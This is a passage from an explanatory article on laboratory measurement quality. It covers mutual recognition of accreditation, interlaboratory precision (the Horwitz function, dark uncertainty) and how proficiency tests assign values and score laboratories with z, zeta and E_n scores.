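They also calculate *U*, the uncertainty of that difference at a confidence level of about 95 percent. Together, *d* and *U* are the institute's degree of equivalence. In an invented example with a reference value of 100.0 mg/kg, an institute that reports 100.2 has *d* = 0.2, and if *U* is 0.3 the result is consistent with the reference. If another institute reports 100.9 with a *U* of 0.4, its *d* of 0.9 is larger than *U*, so its result is not consistent with the reference. It has to find its error or state a larger uncertainty if it wants other institutes to accept its claim. BIPM publishes the accepted claims in a database, where anyone can look up what an institute can measure and how well.

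This is still peer review, and a mistake that every institute shared would go unnoticed. But it is much harder to be lenient about a number an institute has already submitted than about an interview with an assessor.

The two systems depend on each other. Accredited laboratories get their traceability from the institutes, and the CIPM MRA relies on ISO/IEC 17025 as the standard for the institutes' own work. If a country's institute is outside the CIPM MRA, IAF/ILAC advise peer evaluators to consider visiting it, because its errors could affect every accredited laboratory that depends on it. Key comparisons are less useful for tests that have no link to SI units, such as the octane test for petrol.

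### "Accredited once, accepted everywhere"

UKAS, EA and the Swiss government all use some version of this slogan. Taken literally, it is false, because the global arrangement is signed by accreditation bodies, not governments, and they agree only to promote acceptance of each other's accreditations. They promise to follow its terms "to the best of our ability", according to Global ACI's *Signature Sheet, Global-ACI Mutual Recognition Arrangement* for Lithuania. That sheet also lists recognition separately for each activity, with testing dated 2018 and the certification of persons 2019, so a body recognised for one activity may not be recognised for another.

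Which reports a regulator must accept depends on the law that applies to it. The EU has the strongest rule. Under Regulation 765/2008, national authorities must accept reports from laboratories accredited by any member state's body that has passed peer evaluation. The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade is looser and leaves governments a good deal of room to refuse foreign results. It requires them to accept such results "whenever possible", provided they are satisfied that the foreign procedures give equivalent assurance, and to take accreditation into account as a sign of competence.

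Otherwise, regulators choose for themselves. In its letter, Global ACI recommends a clause for them to copy into their rules, requiring results from bodies accredited by a signatory "for the relevant standard and scope". A regulator that adopts the clause in effect makes the slogan true for its own field. EPA has not adopted it for drinking water, so a British laboratory with UKAS accreditation for lead testing would still need American approval before a US water company could use its results to show compliance.

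A regulator can also accept the report but still reject the product, because the importing country may have a lower limit for lead or require a different test method. An accredited report that shows 12 µg/L is equally reliable in both countries, but the water may be legal in only one of them.

If regulators do accept foreign reports, exporters can save money by not repeating tests. An exporter that pays €5,000 for a test and sells in ten countries would spend €50,000 if each country insisted on its own test, but €5,000 if all of them accepted the first (again, invented figures). How often this happens, and how much it saves on average, is less clear. ILAC points to a website with over 95 case studies, all of which identify a clear financial benefit to businesses. Because the collection includes only successes, it is weak evidence about the typical exporter. Comparing a country's exports before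 and after its accreditation body joined would give better evidence, but countries often cut tariffs or reform their regulations around the same time, and the effects would be hard to separate.

Some accreditation bodies are outside the arrangement. In countries without a legal monopoly, an organisation can generally call itself an accreditation body without passing any peer evaluation, and its certificates may look much like any other body's. A customer can check whether Global ACI's list of signatories includes the body for the relevant activity. Absence from the list doesn't prove incompetence. DAkkS was missing for most of 2026, and a regulator that had adopted the recommended clause and read it literally could have rejected German reports until September. New bodies are also absent, because they must operate for three years before they can apply.

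## How much do competent laboratories disagree?

A regulator that accepts a foreign laboratory's report assumes that a domestic laboratory would have reported a similar number. Accrediting both laboratories doesn't guarantee this, because competent people who follow the same written method still get different results. Chemists measure these differences by running a collaborative study, in which a group of laboratories applies one method to the same materials.

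### A test of the method

Unlike a proficiency test, which scores each laboratory, a collaborative study evaluates a method. The usual design for chemistry is in the *Protocol for the design, conduct and interpretation of method-performance studies* (1995), which William Horwitz of the US Food and Drug Administration prepared for the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry (IUPAC). The organiser first checks the method inside one laboratory, because a method that gives erratic results there will also give erratic results across several. At least eight laboratories then report results on at least five materials, such as foods with different amounts of lead. Five laboratories are enough if the instruments are very expensive or rare. Each laboratory normally analyses each material twice, preferably without knowing which samples are duplicates, because an analyst who knows that two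 results should match may be tempted to measure again until they do.

The organiser next looks for outliers. Cochran's test identifies laboratories whose own duplicates differ unusually widely, and Grubbs' tests identify those whose averages lie far from everyone else's. The organiser stops before removing more than two laboratories in nine. The published precision therefore describes a group without its worst performers, and a customer who picks a laboratory at random could get a less reliable result than the published figure suggests. Horwitz does ask organisers to publish all the valid data, and to contact a laboratory about suspect results rather than rely on the statistics alone.

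The international standard for these calculations is the second part of ISO 5725, ISO's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (2025). The new edition corrects typing errors and updates references but keeps the same approach. Part 2 covers only precision, which is how closely results agree with one another. Another part covers trueness, which is how close their average is to the correct value. If a method misses particles of lead, eight laboratories can agree closely on a result that is too low.

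### Splitting the variance

In the ISO 5725 model, each result is the sum of an overall mean, the laboratory's own bias and the random error of that one measurement. If the last two are independent, their variances add:

*s*R² = *s*L² + *s*r²

Here *s*r is the repeatability standard deviation, *s*L is the standard deviation between laboratories, and *s*R is the reproducibility standard deviation. Suppose three laboratories each test one item twice (the results are invented).

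| Laboratory | First result | Second result | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10.0 | 10.2 | 10.1 |
| B | 10.6 | 10.8 | 10.7 |
| C | 9.8 | 10.0 | 9.9 |

The variance of two results is half the square of their difference. Every pair differs by 0.2, so *s*r² is 0.04 / 2 = 0.02 and *s*r is 0.14.

The three averages have a variance of 0.173. Random error accounts for 0.01 of this, because the average of two results has half the repeatability variance of a single result. Subtracting it leaves *s*L² = 0.163, so *s*L is 0.40. Adding the full repeatability variance gives *s*R² = 0.163 + 0.020 = 0.183, so *s*R is 0.43.

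We can use these figures to estimate how far apart two single results can reasonably be. The difference between two results has a standard deviation √2 times that of one result, and 95 percent of differences fall within 1.96 standard deviations, so the 95 percent limit is 1.96 × √2, or about 2.8, times the standard deviation of one result. That limit is 2.8 × 0.14 ≈ 0.4 for two results from the same laboratory and 2.8 × 0.43 ≈ 1.2 for two results from different laboratories. A gap of 0.8 would therefore be a warning sign if both results came from laboratory A, but unremarkable if one came from laboratory B.

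About 89 percent of the variance in this example lies between laboratories, and a laboratory can't detect any of it by repeating its own test. The average of *n* results from one laboratory has a standard deviation of √(*s*L² + *s*r²/*n*), which falls only from 0.43 for a single result to 0.40 for a hundred. If the laboratory estimated the standard uncertainty of its average from the scatter of those hundred results, it would get 0.014, which is too small by a factor of nearly 30. The same arithmetic would apply to an AI evaluator that reran its own tests with one set of prompts and tools.

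Three laboratories are too few for a real study. If laboratory averages follow a normal distribution, the data above are compatible with a true between-laboratory standard deviation anywhere from 0.2 to 2.6. Even with eight laboratories, the true value could be twice the estimate.

### The Horwitz function

Horwitz also compared the results of a great many collaborative studies, mostly of food, and noticed that the spread between laboratories depended mainly on how much of the substance was present. The relative reproducibility standard deviation, in percent, was close to

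2^(1 − 0.5 log₁₀ *C*)

where *C* is the mass fraction, or the mass of the substance divided by the mass of the sample. The spread doubles each time the concentration falls by a factor of 100.

| Concentration | *C* | Predicted spread |
|---|---|---|
| Pure substance | 1 | 2% |
| 1 percent | 10⁻² | 4% |
| 1 part per million | 10⁻⁶ | 16% |
| 10 parts per billion | 10⁻⁸ | 32% |
| 1 part per billion | 10⁻⁹ | 45% |

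The formula's success is surprising because it has no term for the substance, the material or the instrument. *The Horwitz Function Revisited* compared it with 7,502 observations from 1915 to 1995 and found a good fit down to concentrations of about 10 parts per billion. According to the Royal Society of Chemistry's *The amazing Horwitz function* (2004), trials from the 1920s fall on the same curve as trials from the 1990s, despite enormous improvements in instruments.

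The Horwitz function predicts the average spread across methods much better than the spread for any particular method. Thompson, in *The comparison between reproducibility standard deviations from collaborative trials and proficiency tests*, collected 907 food proficiency tests from 2014, in which laboratories could generally choose their own methods. At concentrations between 0.1 parts per million and 10 percent, the median ratio of observed to predicted spread was 1.01, but the ratios had a standard deviation of 0.53. IUPAC's guidance, in *Horwitz ratio*, treats ratios from 0.5 to 2.0 as acceptable in practice. Part of the scatter comes from the small size of most collaborative studies. The Royal Society of Chemistry estimates that a spread calculated from 10 to 20 laboratories can easily be off by 30 percent in either direction.

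Horwitz's formula overestimates disagreement at both very low and very high concentrations. *Recent trends in inter-laboratory precision at ppb and sub-ppb concentrations* (Thompson, 2000) examined nine studies of mould toxins, covering 47 materials, and found a roughly constant spread of 22 percent. The formula predicts that spread at about 120 parts per billion, but it predicts 32 percent at 10 parts per billion and more below that. Laboratories also agree better than predicted when the substance makes up more than about 14 percent of the sample.

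The formula plausibly fails at low concentrations because methods that fit it there could hardly show whether a toxin was present, and nobody would keep using them. Thompson has argued more generally that methods evolve by a kind of natural selection until they are good enough for their purpose. If so, the disagreement between laboratories depends partly on how much agreement their customers need, which might also explain why decades of better instruments didn't reduce it. But nobody has derived the formula from basic principles.

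A litre of water weighs about a kilogram, so the lead limit of 10 µg/L is about 10 parts per billion. At that level, a spread of 22 percent is 2.2 µg/L, and two laboratories could report 7 and 13 µg/L for the same sample without either doing anything unusual. Laboratories probably agree more closely than that on lead in water, since in Thompson's 2014 data those measuring trace metals in food agreed substantially better than the 22 percent figure implies. Still, the 30 percent tolerance for lead in the US rule that J. J. Keller reproduces looks less generous beside these numbers.

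### Five laboratories and one engine

*Quantifying the uncertainties in thermal–optical analysis of carbonaceous aircraft engine emissions* (Sipkens, Corbin and colleagues, 2024) shows the split in real data. Regulators require manufacturers to measure the soot from aircraft engines. Laboratories calibrate the instruments for this using a method that heats a filter and measures the carbon that comes off. Different laboratories had been producing noticeably different calibration factors for the same instrument.

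The researchers collected exhaust from a helicopter engine on 20 filters. Five laboratories, all compliant with ISO/IEC 17025, analysed small discs punched from each filter, using the same procedure, instrument model and software settings. The table gives expanded uncertainties (twice the standard deviation) as percentages of the measured amount. Elemental carbon is roughly the soot, and organic carbon is what comes off first, during slow heating without oxygen.

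| | Within a laboratory | Between laboratories | Reproducibility | Stated by the laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elemental carbon | 6.8 | 16.0 | 17.4 | 12.4 |
| Organic carbon | 12.5 | 7.3 | 14.5 | 14.3 |
| Total carbon | 4.7 | 11.7 | 12.6 | 13.1 |

For elemental and total carbon, about 85 percent of the variance lay between laboratories. Laboratory 5's results were consistently high, and laboratory 1's were consistently low on both of its instruments. Sipkens and colleagues suspect small calibration biases, much like the one from the evaporated lead solution. For organic carbon, most of the variance lay within each laboratory, so repeating a test would have revealed most of the error.

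The stated uncertainties were about right for organic and total carbon but clearly too small for elemental carbon, the quantity that matters for calibration. The instrument's software calculated them from the detection limit and a standard 5 percent allowance, without a careful analysis by each laboratory. If the laboratories give their customers the same figures, they are presenting a software default as their own measurement uncertainty.

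Five laboratories is the minimum under Horwitz's protocol. Each laboratory measured each filter only once, or once per instrument, so the split depends on a statistical model that assumes a laboratory's bias is the same for every filter. The samples were unusually clean, however, and Sipkens and colleagues regard their figures as a lower limit for the method.

### Dark uncertainty

In *Dark uncertainty*, Thompson and Ellison (2011) compared stated uncertainties with reproducibility for a range of chemical methods and found that the stated uncertainties were generally well below the observed spread between laboratories. They called the missing part "dark" because it becomes visible only when somebody compares independent results. *Shades of Dark Uncertainty and Consensus Value for the Newtonian Constant* (2019) adds another possible reason for such a gap, which is that the laboratories are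 measuring slightly different things.

A comparison of lead in tuna gives a starker example than the soot. According to the Analytical Methods Committee's *Dark uncertainty* (2012), the participants' stated uncertainties implied a standard deviation between laboratories of 0.031 parts per million, but the actual figure was 0.122, about four times as large. A few bad laboratories can't explain the gap, because the calculation had already discounted outliers. Outliers may explain more in other fields. In *Interlaboratory comparison of particle filtration efficiency testing equipment* (2024), differences between laboratories made up most of the uncertainty for all but two of the respirator materials, but much of the dark uncertainty came from laboratories that might count as outliers.

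The best-equipped laboratories also disagree by more than their stated uncertainties can explain. Kumar (2026), in *Covariance scaling and a dual-mode torque diagnostic*, examined the sixteen measurements behind the recommended value of the gravitational constant, which sets the strength of gravity. The measurements' stated uncertainties would have to be about 3.5 times as large to account for the disagreement. The committee that recommends the value uses a different criterion and multiplies them by 3.9.

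Physicists at NIST spent ten years repeating one of these measurements, a French one, with the original balance. NIST reports that a colleague hid the answer from the lead researcher, Stephan Schlamminger, by altering some of the recorded masses, so that he couldn't unconsciously steer towards the French value. *Redetermination of the Gravitational Constant with the BIPM torsion balance at NIST* (Schlamminger, Chao and colleagues, 2026) gives a result between 0.02 and 0.03 percent lower than the French one, a difference several times the stated uncertainty. The team used copper and sapphire masses and two ways of reading the force. By Kumar's calculation, the four results disagree with one another by nearly three times what their uncertainties allow. A laboratory can therefore uncover some of its own dark uncertainty by changing the conditions of a test, which plain repetition would not do.

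Laboratories can understate their uncertainty for several reasons. The usual calculation, which produced the ±1.5 µg/L for lead, adds up only the contributions a chemist has thought of, and the Analytical Methods Committee cites a study in which reproducibility was 1.5 to 2 times as large as such sums. Some laboratories rely on repeatability alone, and they were the most likely to make errors far larger than their stated uncertainty. Many also estimate their precision on finely ground, well-mixed control materials that are easier to analyse than a customer's sample. Laboratories also have a commercial reason to state a small uncertainty, since a customer comparing two quotations at the same price will tend to choose the laboratory with the smaller one, and an honest laboratory can lose the job.

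Chemists disagree about the remedy. Some want a fuller list of contributions to the uncertainty, while others would use the reproducibility standard deviation from a collaborative study, which includes unknown effects because each laboratory varies the conditions in its own way. The second approach is probably better for routine chemistry, because the lists are so often incomplete. But the reproducibility standard deviation leaves out any bias caused by the method itself, and it overstates the uncertainty of a laboratory that is better than most.

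The second approach also needs somebody to pay for the study. Thompson says a collaborative trial is almost prohibitively expensive. Proficiency tests produce similar figures almost for free, because accreditation already requires many laboratories to take part in them.

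## How does a proficiency test work, and how is a laboratory scored?

A proficiency test shows a laboratory how far its result lies from a value that the organiser keeps secret until everyone has reported. ISO's *Conformity assessment* (2023), better known as ISO/IEC 17043, sets the requirements for organisers. Signatories of the global arrangement were due to stop recognising accreditation to the 2010 edition after May 2026, according to NATA's *Transition Policy for the Implementation of ISO/IEC 17043:2023* (2023). A companion standard, ISO 13528, last revised in August 2022, covers the statistics and allows a wide range of methods. *The International Harmonized Protocol for the proficiency testing of analytical chemistry laboratories* (Thompson, Ellison and Wood, 2006) recommends a smaller set for chemists.

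### One round

Suppose an organiser wants to test how well laboratories measure lead in drinking water. It needs a large batch of water that resembles ordinary samples and contains a realistic amount of lead. It may pay another company to prepare the batch, but under ISO/IEC 17043 it must plan the scheme, evaluate the laboratories and authorise the reports itself.

The organiser then has to show that the bottles are alike, since otherwise a laboratory's score would depend partly on which bottle it received. It picks at least ten bottles at random and takes two portions from each, and one laboratory analyses all the portions in random order in a single run. Differences between two portions from the same bottle come from the analysis, so larger differences between bottles mean that the water itself is uneven. Thompson and colleagues allow a standard deviation between bottles of up to 0.3 times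 the standard deviation used for scoring, which widens the spread of scores by less than 5 percent. In their example, twelve packets of soya flour had an estimated standard deviation of 0.29 parts per million of copper, under the limit of 0.34. The check can still miss a problem in a few bottles, because ten is a small sample.

The contents must also remain stable in the post. The organiser keeps some packets in the best possible conditions, exposes others to the worst they are likely to meet, and has both groups analysed together. In another example from the protocol, the protected packets averaged 12.66 parts per million and the exposed ones 11.70. The difference was eight times what the protocol allows, so the material was unusable.

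Each laboratory receives a bottle, instructions and a deadline. It should use its routine method, although it usually knows which bottle is the test and can take extra care. Under the protocol, the organiser rejects late results, and a laboratory can't correct or withdraw a submitted result, even if it has only misplaced a decimal point. This is strict but reasonable, because a customer would have received the same wrong number.

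After the deadline, the organiser decides on an assigned value, which it treats as correct, and calculates the scores. Every laboratory gets a report with its own score and a chart of everyone's results, labelled with code numbers instead of names. Most schemes in chemistry run between two and ten rounds a year.

### Travelling items and yes/no answers

The lead test is a simultaneous scheme, because all the laboratories work on their bottles during the same period. In a sequential scheme, which is what "round robin" strictly means, one item travels from laboratory to laboratory. This suits things that can't be divided into identical portions, such as a reference weight. Everyone measures the same object, so differences between items can't affect the results. But the object can wear or get damaged on the way, so it returns to the organiser at intervals for checking. A sequential scheme is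 also slow. If ten laboratories each keep the weight for three weeks, the round takes about seven months, which gives early participants plenty of time to tell later ones what they found.

Some tests give a yes or no instead of a number, such as whether a food sample contains salmonella. The organiser can then only count correct answers, which reveals much less than the distance between a result and the assigned value. A laboratory that is right 90 percent of the time has a 35 percent chance of getting ten items out of ten right, so a perfect score on ten items is weak evidence that a laboratory does better than 90 percent. It would need 29 correct answers in a row to show with 95 percent confidence that it is right at least 90 percent of the time. Few schemes could send that many items in one round.

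Numerical tests can have the same problem at low concentrations. If a laboratory reports "less than 1 µg/L", the organiser can't calculate how far the result is from the assigned value, even though the laboratory may have done the test correctly. Thompson and colleagues advise against substituting zero or half the detection limit for such a result.

### Choosing the assigned value

For lead in water, the organiser can dissolve a known weight of a lead compound in lead-free water and calculate the concentration. This works well for liquids but less well for solids such as soil, because added lead often sits loosely on the surface and is easier to extract than lead that has been there for centuries. Laboratories could then recover nearly all of the added lead and look better than they are.

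The organiser can also send out a certified reference material, whose value is known and traceable. Such materials are expensive, and a participant who recognises one can look up the answer on its certificate. Alternatively, the organiser can ask one or more expert laboratories to measure the batch by the best available methods. According to Thompson and colleagues, getting several laboratories to agree closely enough takes about as much work as certifying a reference material.

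Most organisers in chemistry therefore use a consensus value, which they calculate from the participants' own results. It costs almost nothing and is usually very close to reliable reference values, but it can't show whether the participants as a group are wrong.

### Choosing the standard deviation

The most common score is the z-score, a laboratory's distance from the assigned value divided by the standard deviation for the test:

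*z* = (*x* − *x*a) / σ

Here *x* is the laboratory's result, *x*a the assigned value and σ the standard deviation. By convention, a score between −2 and 2 is acceptable. A score between 2 and 3 in either direction is a warning to look for possible causes, and a score of 3 or more calls for corrective action.

A laboratory's score depends on σ, which the organiser has to choose. Thompson and colleagues want σ to reflect the error that customers can tolerate, and want organisers to announce it in advance. A buyer of scrap gold needs an error below one part in a thousand, because even a small error could cost thousands of euros. For lead in wine, Thompson and colleagues consider a relative standard deviation of 20 percent sensible at most concentrations. Some food schemes use the Horwitz function, on the theory that the usual disagreement between laboratories is roughly what their customers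 accept.

An organiser can also derive σ from a legal tolerance. ISO 13528 gives the example of dividing the permitted error by three, so that a laboratory at the edge of the tolerance scores 3. The American tolerance of 30 percent for lead would give a σ of 10 percent. The laboratory with the evaporated calibration solution, which reported 9 µg/L when the water contained 11, would then score −1.8 and pass without a warning.

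Alternatively, the organiser can use the spread of the results in that round. This is the least satisfactory choice, because about 95 percent of the laboratories then pass in every round, however bad they are. A laboratory's score can also improve from one round to the next only because the others got worse.

### Ten laboratories

Suppose ten laboratories report 9.6, 9.7, 9.8, 9.9, 10.0, 10.1, 10.2, 10.3, 10.4 and 12.5. The last result is clearly far from the others, but its score depends on how the organiser calculates it.

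| Assigned value | Standard deviation | Score for 12.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, 10.25 | Ordinary, 0.83 | 2.7 |
| Median, 10.05 | Scaled median deviation, 0.37 | 6.6 |
| Median, 10.05 | Fixed in advance, 0.5 | 4.9 |

With the ordinary mean and standard deviation, the laboratory gets only a warning, because its own result has pulled the mean towards itself and, more importantly, greatly increased the standard deviation. With ten laboratories, no result can score 3 this way, because the largest possible score among *n* laboratories is (*n* − 1)/√*n*, which is 2.85 for ten. Even if the laboratory had misplaced the decimal point and reported 125, it would have received only a warning.

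The second row uses robust statistics, which change little when a few results are extreme. The median is the middle of the results, here halfway between 10.0 and 10.1. To calculate the scaled median deviation, the organiser finds how far each result lies from the median, takes the median of those distances (0.25) and multiplies it by 1.483. This factor makes the figure comparable to an ordinary standard deviation when results follow a normal distribution. If the last laboratory had reported 125, the median would still be 10.05 and the scaled median deviation 0.37.

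Thompson and colleagues often prefer a robust mean, which gives less weight to results far from the centre and makes fuller use of the others than the median does. In one of their real examples, the results from 68 laboratories had an ordinary standard deviation of 1.96 percentage points, largely because of four extreme results. The robust standard deviation was 0.64 percentage points.

Robust statistics keep an outlier from distorting the scores, but a laboratory's score still depends on how closely the others agreed. If an eleventh laboratory had reported 10.9, it would have scored 2.3 using the robust standard deviation of 0.37, but 1.7 using the fixed 0.5. If customers can accept a standard deviation of 0.5, the warning for scoring 2.3 would be unwarranted. So the third row, with a robust assigned value and a σ fixed in advance, is generally the best of the three.

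### Scores that use uncertainty

Zeta scores and E_n scores take into account the uncertainty that a laboratory states for its result, which a z-score ignores. Suppose the laboratory with the result of 12.5 states a standard uncertainty of 1.5. The assigned value also has an uncertainty, which the organiser can estimate by dividing the robust standard deviation by the square root of the number of laboratories, which gives 0.37/√10 ≈ 0.12. In the table, *u* is a standard uncertainty and *U* is an expanded uncertainty, usually twice as large.

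| Score | Formula | Usual limits | Score for 12.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| z | (*x* − *x*a) / σ | 2 and 3 | 4.9 |
| z-prime | (*x* − *x*a) / √(σ² + *u*(*x*a)²) | 2 and 3 | 4.8 |
| zeta | (*x* − *x*a) / √(*u*(*x*)² + *u*(*x*a)²) | 2 and 3 | 1.6 |
| E_n | (*x* − *x*a) / √(*U*(*x*)² + *U*(*x*a)²) | 1 | 0.8 |

The zeta score of 1.6 means that the result is consistent with the laboratory's own claim. The laboratory said that its result might be off by a few units, and it was off by 2.45. But the z-score of 4.9 means that the result isn't good enough for the purpose. A customer who needs a standard uncertainty of about 0.5 should use another laboratory, even though this one reported its uncertainty honestly.

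Conversely, a laboratory that reports 10.4 with a standard uncertainty of 0.04 has a satisfactory z-score of 0.7 but a zeta score of about 2.8. The laboratory has probably underestimated its uncertainty. Zeta scores are therefore one way to detect dark uncertainty.

A laboratory can always lower its zeta score by stating a larger uncertainty, so the score is hard to interpret without the z-score. An organiser can't tell what uncertainty each laboratory's customers need, so Thompson and colleagues recommend that schemes for routine chemistry normally leave out zeta scores, though laboratories can still calculate their own.

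E_n is essentially the same comparison with expanded uncertainties, so its limit is 1 instead of 2. It is common in calibration, where the stated uncertainty is a large part of what the customer pays for. National metrology institutes apply much the same test in their key comparisons.

The z-prime score accounts for uncertainty in the assigned value. ISO 13528 includes it, but Thompson and colleagues advise against it because it makes scores look normal when the assigned value is too uncertain to judge laboratories by. They prefer to check the ratio *u*(*x*a)²/σ². If the ratio is 0.1 or less, the organiser issues ordinary z-scores. Above 0.1, the organiser labels the scores provisional, up to a second limit that it sets between 0.1 and 0.5. Above that limit, it issues no scores. In the example the ratio is about 0.05, so the ordinary z-score is fine.

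### Chance failures and persistent bias

Even a good laboratory will sometimes get a warning. If its results have no bias and a standard deviation equal to σ, about 4.6 percent of its z-scores will fall beyond 2 in one direction or the other. That is tolerable for one test, but many laboratories measure a long list of metals or pesticides in every round. With 20 independent quantities, the chance of at least one score beyond 2 is

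1 − 0.954²⁰ ≈ 0.61

or 61 percent. The chance of at least one beyond 3 is only about 5 percent. An accreditation body that treated every score above 2 as a failure would therefore fail most such laboratories in any given round. Results that share a calibration or a weighing step aren't independent, so real bad scores tend to come in clusters. A laboratory much more precise than the scheme requires will hardly ever get a warning by chance.

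For the same reason, ranking laboratories by their scores makes little sense. A laboratory that scores 0.3 in one round isn't necessarily better than one that scores 1.7, and they might easily swap places in the next. Thompson and colleagues tell organisers not to publish league tables and warn against averaging scores for different substances. A laboratory that measures nine metals well and lead badly would still have a good average.

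Following one substance over several rounds is more useful. Adding the scores from *n* rounds and dividing by √*n* gives a figure that we can read like a single z-score. The laboratory with the evaporated solution always reports results about 18 percent too low, so with a σ of 10 percent it would score about −1.8 every time. After three rounds the combined score is −5.4/√3 ≈ −3.1, which calls for action, although no single round produced even a warning. At four rounds a year, the fault could affect customers' results for months before anyone noticed.

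This method can also fail. Scores of 1.5, 4.5, −3.6 and 0.6 combine to only 1.5, because the two very poor results, 4.5 and −3.6, largely cancel each other. A chart of the individual scores would make both easy to see.

### When the majority is wrong

Suppose nine of the ten laboratories in a lead test use a method that misses particles from the pipes, and report about 8 µg/L. The tenth dissolves the particles first and correctly reports 11 µg/L. The consensus is 8 µg/L, so with a σ of 10 percent, or 0.8 µg/L, the only correct laboratory scores 3.8 and has to explain its result.

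Thompson and colleagues say this is unusual but does happen, particularly with new substances or materials. The tenth laboratory should send its evidence to the organiser, who normally has a record of the methods the others used. ISO/IEC 17043 also requires a procedure for appeals. The other nine laboratories have no reason to suspect a problem, though, because they all have excellent scores.

The error is easier to spot when the results split into two groups. In one round, the organiser had changed the chemical form in which laboratories were to express their results, which should have made each figure 1.35 times as large. The 65 results clustered around 78.6 and 101.5 parts per million, a ratio of 1.29. The lower group had probably not noticed the change, so the organiser set the assigned value at 101.5. The robust mean, 95.8, would have fallen between the two groups. Robust statistics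 can handle a few outliers, but not a large minority of laboratories that make the same mistake. If nobody can tell which group is right, the organiser should issue no scores.

A consensus value is much less reliable when few laboratories take part. If the laboratories' standard deviation is about equal to σ, the ratio *u*(*x*a)²/σ² is about 1/*n*. Ten laboratories just meet the 0.1 limit, while five have a ratio of 0.2, which allows provisional scores at best. A bad result also shifts the value that the organiser judges it against. Among five laboratories, one that is 5 units too high raises the ordinary mean by 1 unit and so appears only 4 units too high. Thompson and colleagues are wary of consensus values from fewer than about 15 participants. Kuselman and Fajgelj (2010), in *IUPAC/CITAC Guide*, recommend certified reference materials for any scheme with fewer than 30.

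### After a bad score

A bad score shows that something went wrong but doesn't identify the cause. The chemist first checks that day's records for arithmetic errors, wrong weights or volumes, and odd readings on the control charts. If the records don't explain the score, the chemist analyses the leftover test material again in an ordinary run. If the new result is good, the laboratory may have to attribute the first one to an accident it can't identify.

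If the new result is equally bad, the chemist analyses some materials from earlier rounds, whose assigned values are now known. If those results are right, something specific to the latest material is probably interfering with the method. The evaporated solution would make all of them too low, which would suggest a problem with the procedure itself. Results for other metals can help narrow down the cause. If every metal is too low by about the same proportion, the chemist may have weighed or diluted the sample wrongly, but if only lead is too low, the lead calibration is probably at fault.

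The laboratory also has to ask why its own checks, such as the daily control sample, missed the fault. If the chemist had made the control sample from the faulty solution, replacing the solution would correct future results, but the check would still miss a similar fault. An assessor will want to see the investigation, what the laboratory changed, and later results that show the change worked.

### Who has to take part

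The policy ILAC-P9 (ILAC, 2024) sets out how accreditation bodies should apply the ISO/IEC 17025 requirement that laboratories compare their results with those of other laboratories. A laboratory must take part in proficiency testing if a suitable scheme is available and its risk assessment shows a need. Each laboratory must draw up a plan for taking part. Before granting accreditation, the accreditation body must check that the laboratory has taken part satisfactorily in tests that represent its proposed scope. It must also follow up poor results.

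A scheme counts as available if a competent organiser already runs it in a language the laboratory understands and can provide results soon enough. It counts as appropriate if it resembles the laboratory's normal work. A laboratory doesn't have to take a separate proficiency test for everything on its scope, which would often be impossible. It can group closely related measurements and take at least one proficiency test for each group, at intervals that depend on the risk. Lead and cadmium in water might share a group if the laboratory measures both in the same way, but bacteria would need a different one. To judge the risk, ILAC suggests considering staff turnover, the difficulty of the method and how customers use the results, with particular caution in forensic science, food safety and medicine.

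There is little evidence on how often proficiency tests should be run. Thompson and colleagues knew of only one reliable study, in which going from three to six rounds a year made no significant difference to performance. They still see little value in testing routine work much less often than twice a year.

UKAS (2026), a draft policy put out for consultation in May, is slightly firmer than ILAC's policy. Under the draft, all accredited laboratories must take part in proficiency testing where schemes are available and relevant to their scope, and must be ready to justify staying out of a suitable one. An applicant with a bad score can become accredited only after showing that it has removed the cause. UKAS recommends using accredited schemes where they exist. Eurachem, a European network for analytical chemistry, also suggests judging an organiser by its experience and the reliability of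 its assigned values.

A proficiency test is an interlaboratory comparison that judges the participants against criteria fixed in advance. Collaborative studies, key comparisons and comparisons that assign a value to a reference material have other purposes, and their organisers have to assume from the start that the laboratories are competent, because the results would otherwise be of little use. The five laboratories that measured soot from a helicopter engine were not taking a proficiency test, because nobody had set a pass mark. ILAC and UKAS accept such comparisons as evidence about a laboratory only if no suitable proficiency test is available.

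A laboratory with an unusual test can also arrange its own comparison with a few others. EA (2021) calls a comparison small if seven or fewer laboratories organise it among themselves. EA's *Guidelines for the assessment of the appropriateness of small interlaboratory comparisons* (2026) help assessors decide whether such a comparison is good enough to count, but following them does not replace accreditation as an organiser. But if two laboratories swap samples and disagree, neither knows which of them is wrong. Testing a reference material, or a sample with a known amount of lead added, would help more than swapping again.

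If no comparison of any kind is possible, UKAS requires the laboratory to use other means, such as reference materials and repeat tests, to show that its results remain valid. ILAC adds that the accreditation body must check that the alternative is effective. Repeat tests alone would rarely be enough, because they don't reveal bias. An independent reference material would reveal it, but fields without proficiency tests often lack reference materials too.

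## Do accredited laboratories that pass their proficiency tests give better results?

Accredited laboratories that pass their proficiency tests probably give somewhat better results, mainly because they make fewer gross errors. The evidence is thinner than one might expect after nearly eighty years of accreditation. An ideal study would put a random half of a few hundred unaccredited laboratories through accreditation, and later send all of them disguised samples with known contents. The main studies instead compare laboratories that chose accreditation with laboratories that didn't, usually using proficiency tests that both groups knew they were taking.

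### Accredited and unaccredited laboratories

The fairest comparison comes from food testing. FAPAS, a large British proficiency testing scheme, asks participants whether the method they used was accredited. *The relationship between accreditation status and performance in a proficiency test* (Thompson, Mathieson and colleagues, 2009) compared results from accredited and non-accredited methods for fifty combinations of substance and food, picked at random from the scheme's 2006 reports. With outliers set aside, the two groups differed significantly in centre or spread for a few combinations, but no more than chance could explain. (At the usual 5 percent level, two or three of fifty comparisons would look significant even if accreditation had no effect.) Outliers, however, were about twice as common in the non-accredited group.

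Suppose the outlier rates were 3 percent for accredited methods and 6 percent for others (invented figures). A food company that switched to an accredited method would notice no difference in most of its results but avoid three gross errors in every hundred tests. That could easily be worth the money, since a gross error can trigger a needless recall or let contaminated food through.

Self-selection could have skewed this comparison in either direction. Laboratories pay to take part in FAPAS, so the worst unaccredited ones are presumably missing, which would make accreditation look less useful than it is. But laboratories tend to seek accreditation for the tests they perform most often, so some of the outliers may come from lack of practice with an unusual method. The question also concerned the method rather than the laboratory, so an accredited laboratory that used a method outside its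 scope counted as non-accredited, despite having the same staff and management system. This probably blurred the comparison.

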